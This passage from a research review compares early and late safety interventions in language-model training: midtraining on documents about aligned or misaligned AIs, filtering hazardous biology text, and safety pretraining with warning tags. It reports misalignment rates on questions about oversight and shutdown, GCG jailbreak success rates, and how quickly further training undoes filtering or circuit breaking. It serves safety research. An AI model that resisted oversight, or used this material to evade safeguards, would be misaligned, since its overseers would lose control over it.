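At this stage, continued training overstates the effect in both directions. The difference in the amount of synthetic text can't explain this, since the models trained from scratch had far more of it and changed the least. In Korbak's study, by contrast, the models trained with the most feedback scored best.

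The ratios for misaligned documents are much less informative than those for aligned ones, because the from-scratch effect is so small and depends on when it is measured. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout had a considerably higher misalignment rate when midtraining began. That rate fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though misaligned documents still made up 1% of the text. Tice and colleagues found this surprising and saw no obvious mistake in their setup to explain it. A ratio taken just before midtraining would therefore have been closer to 1.

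A rate of 50.8% is also about what random guessing would produce. The baseline's 44.7% is close to that too, and the baseline favoured one answer position more than the other models did, which pulls an average over both orders towards 50%. But the late arms trained on misaligned documents show a clear preference for the misaligned action, with rates of 67% and 74%.

### The reversal after post-training

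Every model then went through the same post-training. Supervised fine-tuning came first, training each model to imitate example answers from 2.15 million conversations, including about 150,000 safety examples. Then direct preference optimization trained it to prefer the better of two answers. The fine-tuning alone covered about 4 billion tokens, four times as many as the continued-training stage. The results below are for the main questions without a system prompt (a standing instruction that developers can place before a conversation).

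| Documents | Arm | Misalignment rate | Effect in points | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 34.9% | | |
| Aligned | Throughout | 13.2% | −21.7 | 1 |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 24.2% | −10.7 | 0.49 |
| Aligned | Continued | 15.2% | −19.7 | 0.91 |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 26.9% | −8.0 | 1 |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 44.6% | +9.7 | −1.21 |
| Misaligned | Continued | 45.7% | +10.8 | −1.35 |

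Training on aligned documents throughout was the weakest of the three designs before post-training and the strongest after it. Its misalignment rate rose by 4 points during post-training, while the rates in the late arms rose by 14 and 18. Tice and colleagues attribute such increases to a mismatch in the data. Their documents are about deception and the pursuit of power, while the safety examples in post-training are mostly about harmful requests from users. That may explain why the rates rose at all, but it doesn't explain why they rose so much more in the late arms, since every arm had the same post-training.

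The late arms used the same documents, but the continued model kept 0.91 of the from-scratch effect, while the midtraining-only model kept about half. Whether "late" training is good enough therefore depends on which kind is used.

For misaligned documents, the from-scratch model ended up 8 points below the baseline and the continued model almost 11 points above it. A group that ran only the continued arm would have concluded that stories about misbehaving AIs make assistants worse, and one that ran only the from-scratch arm would have concluded the opposite. The same split appears under all four system-prompt conditions and on both sets of questions, but these eight results come from the same few trained models, so they aren't independent confirmations.

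Post-training had a similar effect on all three models that had seen misaligned documents. The misalignment rate fell by 24 points in the from-scratch model, 23 in the midtraining-only model and 28 in the continued model, compared with only 10 in the baseline. The from-scratch model finished below the baseline largely because it had started only 6 points above it, while the others had started 22 and 29 points above. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

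### The missing control

Tice and colleagues compare the continued models with the baseline after midtraining. They don't describe a control model that continued training without the synthetic documents, so part of the measured effect could come from the extra training itself.

This is unlikely to explain the reversal. Ordinary text would have had to raise the baseline's final misalignment rate by more than 10.8 points for the continued effect to turn negative. The midtraining-only arm points the same way and has a proper control, because the baseline went through the same midtraining without the documents.

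Comparing the two continued models with each other also avoids the problem, since they had the same schedule and differed only in their synthetic documents. After post-training, their misalignment rates were 30.5 points apart, compared with 13.7 points for the two models trained from scratch. By this measure, the difference between the effects of good and bad descriptions of AI appeared more than twice as large with continued training, even though it used one-eleventh as many documents.

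The missing control matters more for the share of 0.91. If a billion tokens of ordinary text had lowered the baseline's final rate by 3 points, the effect in the continued arm would have been 16.7 points instead of 19.7, and the share would have been 0.77.

### Questions without matching documents

The documents closely match the main questions, so a model could have learned what an AI does in those situations without learning much about AIs in general. The held-out questions test for this.

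| Documents | Arm | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 39.6% | 29.2% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 4.3% | 21.6% |
| Aligned | Continued | 0.6% | 12.6% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 40.1% | 19.0% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 59.8% | 37.9% |
| Misaligned | Continued | 67.9% | 39.0% |

After post-training, the continued arm reproduced 0.85 of the effect that aligned documents had in the from-scratch model, and the midtraining-only arm reproduced 0.39. With misaligned documents, the from-scratch model was 10 points below the baseline and the continued model was 10 points above it. Before post-training, misaligned documents seen throughout training had no measurable effect on these questions, so calculating the share reproduced would be meaningless.

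The models had therefore learned more than a list of answers. But the held-out questions have the same author and two-option format as the main ones, and share many of their themes, including oversight, shutdown and self-modification. A question from the textbook about whether to report a newly discovered loophole is fairly similar to a document about an AI that reports a security flaw.

Another experiment suggests that this closeness matters. Tice and colleagues took models trained without most discussion of AI and tried other kinds of text in midtraining, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. The novels worked much worse than the scenario documents, even though they came to about 880 million tokens and the scenario documents to 500 million. The researchers say the main reason may be that the scenario documents are more similar to the test questions.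 They also point out that much of a novel's text is plot and scenery.

On personality questionnaires, the aligned documents lowered base models' scores for traits such as manipulativeness but barely affected general traits such as extraversion. Post-training removed most of these differences.

### The cost in general ability

Tice and colleagues tested the post-trained models on seven benchmarks. The table shows the average score and the scores on the four benchmarks where the models differed most clearly: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC-Easy (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems).

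| Documents | Arm | MMLU | ARC-Easy | PIQA | GSM8K | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 53% | 85% | 66% | 35% | 49% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 51% | 74% | 55% | 30% | 45% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 47% | 83% | 58% | 37% | 47% |
| Aligned | Continued | 47% | 83% | 63% | 36% | 47% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 51% | 80% | 54% | 37% | 46% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 53% | 84% | 58% | 36% | 48% |
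| Misaligned | Continued | 52% | 85% | 63% | 38% | 49% |

On average, aligned documents lowered scores by 4 points when they appeared throughout training and by 2 when they appeared only in continued training, which takes less compute. The individual benchmarks don't follow this ratio. The loss on ARC-Easy was 11 points from scratch and 2 with continued training, but the loss on MMLU was three times as large with continued training as from scratch. The researchers describe MMLU as largely stable, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 6 points in both arms that added the documents late.

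Some of this is probably noise. The from-scratch runs used a different data order from the baseline, which Tice and colleagues mention as a possible cause of the fluctuations. When they repeated the aligned arms on filtered data, the from-scratch model lost nothing on ARC-Easy or PIQA. A continued run can roughly indicate whether an intervention badly damages a model, but these results give little reason to trust its result on any single benchmark.

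### Filtering out discussion of AI

A developer could also remove bad examples of AI behaviour, which Tice and colleagues did with a list of search terms. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "large language models", were enough on their own to remove a document, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The researchers chose the terms to catch all 230 hand-labelled examples of text about hostile AIs or other non-human minds, and accepted that the list would also catch a lot of harmless text. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, including a news story about a public meeting on military AI ethics. They replaced the flagged documents with repeats of the remaining ones.

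The filtered base model had a misalignment rate of 30.9% on the main questions, against 44.7% for the baseline, and 21.7% against 39.6% on the held-out questions. A lack of information about how AIs behave would not produce this result, because it should move the rate towards 50%. After post-training, the filtered model's rate on the main questions was 30.8%, only 4 points below the baseline's. Adding aligned documents without filtering lowered the rate by 22 points.

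Every filtered model was trained on filtered text from the start of pretraining, so this study doesn't show what effect filtering would have if it began only in continued training.

Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run per arm, and their error bars show variation between prompts, not between training runs. But they trained all three aligned arms a second time on filtered text, which gives a rough idea of how much the shares can vary. In the table below, each share compares a late arm with the from-scratch arm trained on the same kind of text, after post-training and on the main questions.

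| System prompt | Midtraining only, unfiltered | Midtraining only, filtered | Continued, unfiltered | Continued, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| "You are an AI assistant" | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| The same, with "helpful" | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| The same, with "helpful, honest, and harmless" | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The share for continued training ranges from 0.75 to 1.24, so 0.91 is only a rough estimate. Continued training reproduced at least three-quarters of the effect of aligned documents and beat midtraining alone in every row, although once by a very small margin. There is no such repetition for misaligned documents, so the evidence for the reversal comes from a single from-scratch run.

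### The same dose, early or late

Tice and colleagues didn't train a model from scratch with only 500 million synthetic tokens, or continue training one with 5.5 billion, so they can't separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of the dose. The dose may matter less than the elevenfold difference suggests, since misalignment rates usually settled early in midtraining, when the models had seen only a fraction of the 500 million tokens. More misaligned documents also didn't always lead to more misalignment, since the arm with the most of them ended up less misaligned than the baseline.

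Minder and colleagues did match the dose when they compared models that saw moral reflections from the first token with models that saw the same reflections only in midtraining. The reflections averaged about 53 tokens and appeared in about a tenth of the documents. The researchers then gave the models moral dilemmas that AI systems might face and that no training text had targeted.

In 3B-parameter models, early reflections lowered the rate of risky choices by about 18 points compared with ordinary pretraining, while the same reflections added in midtraining didn't lower it at all. In 1.7B-parameter models trained on a fifth as much text, the gap between early and late was only about 4 points, so a pilot study at that scale would have missed most of the difference.

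Models given the synthetic documents late resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, as well as models given them early, or slightly better. A researcher who tested only jailbreaks would therefore have seen no benefit from adding the documents early.

This makes it risky to apply the 0.91 from Tice and colleagues to other tests. Their late documents showed how an AI behaves in situations much like those in the test. In Minder's study, the late reflections never described the test situations, and they did not influence the models' choices there. The comparison isn't perfect, because Minder's late stage trained only on reflections and ran for about 73,000 steps, replacing an ordinary final stage of about 25,000. The early advantage on the dilemmas also appeared only when the post-training answers came from the same constitution (a written list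 of values) as the reflections, and the post-training used by Tice and colleagues had no such match.

### Replies and larger models

The most direct reply was OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, whose first author, Tomek Korbak, also worked on the 2023 feedback study. His team took a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained it on 340 million tokens of the documents from Tice and colleagues, using aligned documents in one run and misaligned ones in another. A third run skipped this stage. The team then used reinforcement learning to train all three models to reason through mathematics, coding and other problems, with no safety training.

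On the original questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with narrower gaps than among the smaller models. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversations, the two models trained on documents behaved similarly on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained without that stage. As agents, the three models did not differ significantly on average. On a benchmark of concern for people's well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents.

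OpenAI ran no from-scratch arm, so its results can't confirm or refute the reversal. They do show that misaligned documents can accompany better behaviour even when a model sees them late, which makes it less likely that such a result requires early exposure. They also suggest that agreement between the two designs on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of how models behave as agents. The researchers note that earlier interventions might persist better through reinforcement learning, but they chose midtraining because it is easier to test safely and developers are more likely to adopt it.

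Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained base models of up to 110B parameters on as many as a billion tokens of synthetic documents. They also trained control models on the same amount of unrelated text, a kind of control that Tice and colleagues lacked. In their main experiment, the documents describe AI dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

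When the motives later came into conflict, a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the figure dropped to 13%, although the model could still recite the charter and still claimed to prefer it. A little contrary fine-tuning can therefore override the effect of late documents on a model's choices while leaving its knowledge and stated values intact. Baines and colleagues didn't train a model from scratch either, so it is unknown whether one trained on the charter documents from the start would have followed the charter more often after the same fine-tuning.

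In a December 2025 forum post, Tice and colleagues reported that harmless further fine-tuning made their post-trained models drift back towards the rates they had after midtraining. That would have made the base-model results, where the late arms look strongest, a better guide to deployed models. But in the February 2026 version of their paper, they found no such drift after fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models mostly kept the rates they had at the end of post-training.

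In the other test, the researchers used subtly dangerous medical, financial or sports advice to fine-tune the baseline, the filtered model and the two from-scratch models with added documents. All four became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining consistently protected them. The researchers didn't include the late arms in this test. O'Brien, a co-author, has since mentioned follow-up work on making a model's character more robust to this kind of training, with modestly positive results so far.

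Most of the follow-up research uses late training alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on synthetic documents about their intended values just before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning can then adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. Young describes an experiment that midtrains a 120B-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehave only in a special mode triggered by a new token. The aim is to confine misalignment to that mode.

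Both Young's experiment and the original study come from Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England. In its 2026 research agenda, the group writes that it is moving away from full pretraining runs because midtraining "can do the job". It adds that late training lets it use larger and more capable open models, and that AI companies find late interventions easier to adopt. These are good practical reasons, and the results for aligned documents partly support the decision. But in the group's data, midtraining alone produced between half and four-fifths of the from-scratch effect on the main questions. The decision also makes it less likely that anyone will soon repeat the from-scratch run with misaligned documents, whose result would not have been expected from either late arm.

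## Hazardous biology text filtered from a suite of 6.9B models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9B-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents on dangerous biology. Tice and colleagues started their late arms from the unfiltered checkpoint. The filtered models scored much lower on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as the unfiltered model on general benchmarks. But every filtered model had the filter in both pretraining and midtraining, so the study can't show the benefit of filtering only the late data. The best evidence on that comes from much smaller models, in which filtering was considerably less effective when it started late.

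### A keyword list and a classifier

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran the project with the UK AI Security Institute. All the pretraining runs began from the same random weights, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, a page that accompanies the released weights. This removes one source of chance differences between the runs. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, which the paper calls annealing. Half of the midtraining text was new web pages, and the rest was mostly academic papers, Wikipedia and instruction examples. The researchers included a lot of science so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for a filter to make a visible difference.

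The filter first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from scientific papers on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, which make up more than 90% of the total, stay in the training data. A small classifier then estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. In the paper's simplified example, the keyword search flags a reminder to cover your cough so that you don't spread pathogens, but the classifier lets it through.

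O'Brien and colleagues used two versions of this filter. The strict version skips the classifier and drops every document the keyword list catches, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The lenient version drops only those the classifier also rejects, about 5% of midtraining documents. On a test set that included web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it caught was irrelevant, so strict filtering also removes a lot of harmless biology.

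The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once to keep the amount of training equal. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation, even with the classifier used in both stages.

### The benchmark and its two stricter subsets

The researchers measured the effect with the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark. The questions cover facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work, so the score is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

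Test-takers can do much better than that without knowing the answers. Always picking the longest option scores 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models only the options, the models scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers therefore made two stricter subsets. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions, and the model sees each option separately. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds each answer, adjusted for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. They left out questions that need the full list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

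The measured effect of filtering depends heavily on the subset of questions. The model with strict filtering throughout scored 12.9 points below the unfiltered model on the full benchmark, 8.5 points below it on the 868 harder-to-guess questions, and 24 points below it on the 405 guessable ones, which other models could answer blind. One possible reason for the larger gap on guessable questions is that recognizing a plausible answer also takes some familiarity with biology, which the filtered model lacked.

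### Four combinations of filters

The main results combine the two versions of the filter across the two stages of training. The proxy score is the average score on the two stricter subsets. The general knowledge score is the average across four benchmarks covering exam questions, everyday physical reasoning, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing a sensible continuation.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Harder-to-guess questions | Options not shown | Average proxy score | General knowledge |
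|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Lenient | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Lenient | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 56.2% |

Every combination lowered the proxy score by 9 to 10 points. Guessing gives 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 14.7 points above chance, and the filters removed about three-fifths to two-thirds of that margin. When the options weren't shown, the filtered models scored at or near chance, so a much stronger effect couldn't have shown up on this subset.

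General knowledge barely changed. Most of the apparent gains come from the last-word benchmark, where scores varied by 7 points between models. Scores on the exam questions fell by up to 1.8 points.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models did badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 keyword-filtered documents of multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about 2 points on the harder-to-guess questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points, so the filtered model does seem to have learned less. None of these models went through full post-training, so the study doesn't show whether the gap would be the same in an assistant.

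In the table, a stricter filter lowered the proxy score slightly more in pretraining than in midtraining, but the differences are too small to mean much. In pretraining, it lowered the score by 1.1 points in one comparison and by 0.1 in the other. In midtraining, it lowered the score by 0.5 points in one comparison and raised it by 0.5 in the other. The paper reports both 35.4% and 34.7% for the same strictly filtered model on the 868 harder-to-guess questions, a gap larger than three of these four changes.

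### The missing late arm

The four filtered models can be used to compare one filter with another. The study has no model with unfiltered pretraining and filtered midtraining, which would be needed to measure the effect of late filtering. It also has no model with filtered pretraining and unfiltered midtraining, which would show how much of the hazardous knowledge a model can learn in the last 50 billion tokens.

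Both experiments are possible with public checkpoints. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the online collection of the models, includes one that finished pretraining on unfiltered text and hasn't been through midtraining. A researcher could train it on the filtered midtraining data and compare the result with two models that already exist. The finished unfiltered model is the right control, because it went through the same midtraining from the same checkpoint without the filter. The model with strict filtering throughout supplies the from-scratch effect. If the late filter were also strict, then

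share reproduced = (39.7 − score with late filtering) ÷ (39.7 − 29.9)

A full training run took about 15,600 GPU hours, so midtraining alone should take about 1,400 and cost roughly $2,500 at $1.75 per GPU hour. The opposite experiment could start from one of the released checkpoints with filtered pretraining. Both experiments would vary only the timing of the filtering.

The late filter could have more effect than midtraining's 9% share of the tokens suggests, because midtraining contains so much science that about a fifth of all the documents the strict filter caught were in this stage. The model would still have been trained on the other four-fifths before the filter began. The available checkpoints could give an early hint of the result. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the page for the baseline model, lists 101 checkpoints from pretraining and 11 from midtraining. If the unfiltered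 model's proxy score hardly rises over those 11, midtraining adds little new knowledge for a late filter to keep out, and the filter could help only if the model lost what it had already learned.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested filtering late in training, starting from the unfiltered checkpoint. Tice and colleagues came closest, but they used that checkpoint to test the effect of adding documents.

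### Late filtering in smaller models

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) did vary when filtering starts. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered individual tokens, because a mostly harmless document can contain a few sentences on the unwanted topic, as when an article about water-saving greenhouses mentions salmonella. In this experiment, the model still saw the medical tokens as context, but the loss excluded them, so the model wasn't trained to predict them.

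The researchers trained series of models with up to 521M parameters, and the series differed only in when filtering began. Delaying the filter until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

"Ten times less effective" doesn't mean that the share reproduced was 0.1. Rathi and Radford measure a filter by the computation it wastes. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the computation, the slowdown is 100. Loss falls roughly as a power of computation, so the logarithm of the loss rises in proportion to the logarithm of the slowdown. If filtering from the start gives a slowdown of S and late filtering gives S/10, then on this scale

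share reproduced = log(S/10) ÷ log S = 1 − 1/log₁₀ S

The share is 0.5 for a 100-fold slowdown and about 0.67 for a 1,000-fold one. A tenfold loss of effectiveness can therefore leave half or more of the effect on the model's predictions. A developer who cares about how much more computation an attacker would need because of the filter may find the first description more useful.

Suppressing knowledge later in pretraining can make it harder for a model to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents throughout pretraining and, at regular intervals, used some of them to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting them. They began this suppression at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%, with the same number of suppression steps each time. Models with later starts needed more medical text to regain the lost ability. In 521M-parameter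 models, starting immediately gave about 85% of the resistance to relearning that the latest start gave, and did less damage to general and biology knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model may need to develop separate representations of medicine before training can damage them selectively.

These results don't contradict those of Rathi and Radford, because the corpus was filtered from the start in every arm and only the timing of the suppression varied. But they make it risky to assume that the same rule about timing applies to every way of removing knowledge.

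### Training filtered models on the removed kind of text

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the reverse by training their finished models further on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the unwanted topics. The filtered models still didn't reach the unfiltered model's level.

Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model for comparison, trains a small add-on to scramble the model's internal activity when it processes text on a chosen topic. It worked about as well as filtering on the original questions, but further training undid its effect more than ten times sooner. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid it, while the same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

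This test compares the two designs for adding hazardous text, although filtering removes it. The unfiltered model saw hazardous text throughout its training, so it serves as the from-scratch arm, with the filtered model as its control. The continued arm is the filtered model trained further on hazardous text, and the run on Wikipedia text can serve as its control. Continued training reproduced less than the full from-scratch effect, but the arms are badly matched. If the documents removed by the strict filter were of average length, they came to about 47 billion tokens, roughly 150 times what the continued models saw. They were also mostly web pages, while the hazardous text used in continued training consisted of papers.

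So the test can't replace the missing late arm, but it does affect how one should run that arm. A late-filtered model would already have learned the material. Its score might fall as it trained on other text, but the knowledge might then come back as easily as it did after circuit breaking. Researchers would therefore need to measure how fast the model relearns the material as well as its score at the end of training.

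Other studies have found filtering easier to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed one category of proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Continued training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance with little compute. Using the same data that had been filtered out may explain part of the difference from the 6.9B models.

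Maiwald and colleagues treat the 305-million-token run as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, and they estimate its cost at under $100. In the original paper, O'Brien and colleagues present it as an amount of training their models withstood. They agree that it is small in absolute terms, but argue that obtaining good data would be harder for an attacker than paying for the computation.

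Filtering's large advantage over methods applied after training also depends on the kind of filter and the measure. For their 1.8B-parameter models, Rathi and Radford counted the further training needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. A model trained with medical tokens removed from its data needed 13 times as much as one that had gone through unlearning, a procedure for erasing knowledge from a trained model. A model trained with ordinary document filtering, the kind used in the 6.9B suite, needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearned model. Matching that loss may be easier than learning facts well enough to answer questions about them, so these figures don't refute the larger advantage.

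Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model never saw the data, either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) altered the unfiltered 6.9B model's weights without changing its outputs, and the altered model then relearned more slowly than the strictly filtered one.

### Deliberately incorrect documents

O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching a filtered model false information would make it even harder to retrain. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on the unwanted topics in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other mixed the subject with school-level cell biology until it was close to nonsense. They added these documents to the midtraining data of strictly filtered models.

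The documents seemed to slow later relearning slightly on the multiple-choice questions, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that adding them worked better than filtering alone. The proxy score often rose, which surprised the researchers because false statements shouldn't teach a model correct facts.

Their explanation is that the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess. This fits the large effect of filtering on the guessable questions. They also suspect that the false claims didn't form a consistent picture that a model could believe, because each paper was rewritten separately. Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents in a proof of concept.

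Neither explanation has been tested directly. One test would be to train another copy of the filtered model on the same amount of accurate, harmless biology text. If its proxy score rose as much, familiarity would be the likely cause. The experiment also used the incorrect documents only late in training, so it is unknown whether they would work better if included throughout pretraining.

### Precise knowledge and general dispositions

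Filtering worked well for biology, but two other 2025 studies had found that removing toxic or otherwise harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested a pair of 1.7B-parameter models from one of these studies. The filtered model was only slightly better than the other at resisting further training on harmful answers, and considerably worse at resisting prompts that contained a few examples of such answers.

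They propose that filtering suits precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, which a model can learn only from a small part of its training data. Without those documents, the model has little from which to reconstruct the facts. Dispositions such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on rare facts, so a model can develop them from all kinds of text. It may even need to see some bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

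Tice and colleagues' results fit this idea, since most of the difference from filtering out discussion of AI disappeared after post-training. The 2023 feedback study fits less well, because training from scratch on filtered data clearly reduced toxic output, although adversarial prompts still worked on the models.

Rathi and Radford are more optimistic and expect their results to extend to dispositions. They also found that a model can learn to refuse questions on a topic it knows little about. After the same refusal training, models trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. They attribute this to the model only having to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. Toxicity is harder to recognize because toxic sentences are made of ordinary words.

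So far, the evidence for this distinction comes from comparing studies that used different models, filters and attacks. A better test would filter the same corpus once to remove a body of facts and once to remove a disposition, starting each kind of filtering early in training in some runs and late in others. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering out facts should work much better when it starts early, while filtering out a disposition should do little to make a model more robust, whether it starts early or late.

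## Safety data introduced after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Data that teaches a model how to behave, like filtering, can be introduced partway through pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7B-parameter models from scratch and added the same package of rewritten text, refusals and warning tags at the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. With ordinary text generation, models given the package after 20% or 60% usually complied with the fewest harmful requests. Starting at 0% usually worked best when the researchers used the warning tags to steer the model's output.

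The study nearly isolates the effect of timing, but the models given safety data later also saw less of it. Before the safety data was introduced, these models had trained only on text rated safe, so they were very different from a checkpoint trained on ordinary web pages.

### The safety package

The package comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a project that all five members of Sam's team had worked on. Two classifiers first score each document's safety from 0 (safe) to 5, and the higher score is used so that as little harmful text as possible gets through.

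The simplest intervention is removal, which keeps only documents with a score of 0. The others make some use of the harmful documents:

- **Rephrasing.** Llama 3.1 8B rewrites documents with scores of 1 to 3 so that they keep the facts but add context. In one example, the caption of a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewrites come to about 100 billion tokens.
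- **Refusals.** Documents with scores of 4 or 5 become conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker declines, explains why and may suggest an alternative.
- **Moral education.** A model turns these conversations into articles of the kind found on educational websites.
- **Warning tags.** A special token marks potentially unsafe content. It appears at random in about 5% of the positions in unsafe text and never in safe text. It works much like the "bad" label in conditional training, but it can turn up anywhere in a passage.

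Maini and colleagues applied the full set of interventions from the start of pretraining. They then gave each model safety training and fine-tuned it on GSM8K math word problems. Benign fine-tuning like this often weakens a model's refusals, even though the data contains nothing harmful. The table shows the attack success rate after this fine-tuning, meaning the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

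| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% |
| Score 0 and rephrased text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The full package, with tags used for steering | 8.4% |

Removal alone made the model slightly less safe, which the researchers attribute to its never having encountered harmful material.

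### What each model read first

Sam and colleagues trained each model on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. That is about 18 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, and far more relative to model size than any of Korbak's models received. Each run took about 5,000 GPU hours.

| Start of the interventions | Safe-only text first | Text with interventions afterwards |
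|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion tokens |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion |
| Never (called 100%) | 600 billion | None |

The last column counts all text after the start point, not only the safety data. The model that never gets the package is equivalent to one trained on filtered data throughout.

The start point therefore determines both when the safety data begins and when the filter that keeps harmful topics out of training ends. In the runs with warning tags, it is also when the model first trains on harmful text itself, with the tags already in it. Sam and colleagues chose this order partly by analogy with people, who tend to learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars.

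A released checkpoint has usually been trained on a good deal of harmful text with no warnings, so a late intervention has to change whatever habits that text produced. The models in this study had few such habits, so their results don't show whether bad behaviour is harder to unlearn than good behaviour is to learn, an idea from the 2023 feedback study. Testing it would have required a model trained on unfiltered text for the first 60% of the run and on the safety package after that.

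### Steering with the warning tag

The researchers used top-k sampling for standard decoding. The model picks each token at random from the ten most likely, weighted by their probabilities, and stops after 256 tokens.

The safety-aware alternative, SafeBeam, is a version of beam search, which develops several possible answers in parallel. Here there are ten, called beams, and each step works as follows:

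1. The algorithm extends every beam with each of several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended beam, it looks up the probability that the warning tag would come next.
3. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the ten that the model considers most likely overall.

The tag never becomes part of the answer. Its probability is useful because of how the researchers placed it in the training data. If unsafe text has a tag in 5% of its positions and safe text has none, then a model that has learned this pattern perfectly will predict

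p(tag next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × p(unsafe | text so far)

For example, suppose someone asks for help breaking into a neighbour's email. One candidate answer begins by listing steps and has a tag probability of 3%, which corresponds to an estimated 60% chance that the text is unsafe. Another begins with an apology and has a tag probability of 0.2%, which corresponds to 4%. SafeBeam would probably drop the first and keep the second, even if the model would otherwise be more likely to generate the first.

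The algorithm always discards half of the candidates, so it keeps the less harmful half even when every continuation is harmful. Sam and colleagues also describe a stricter rule for this situation, in which generation stops as soon as the model produces the tag and the user gets a standard refusal.

### Results for each start time

The researchers tested the models straight after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and after one further pass through GSM8K. They also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. The paper plots the attack success rates but doesn't give the numbers, so the table lists the start times with the best results.

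| Test | Best start, standard decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |

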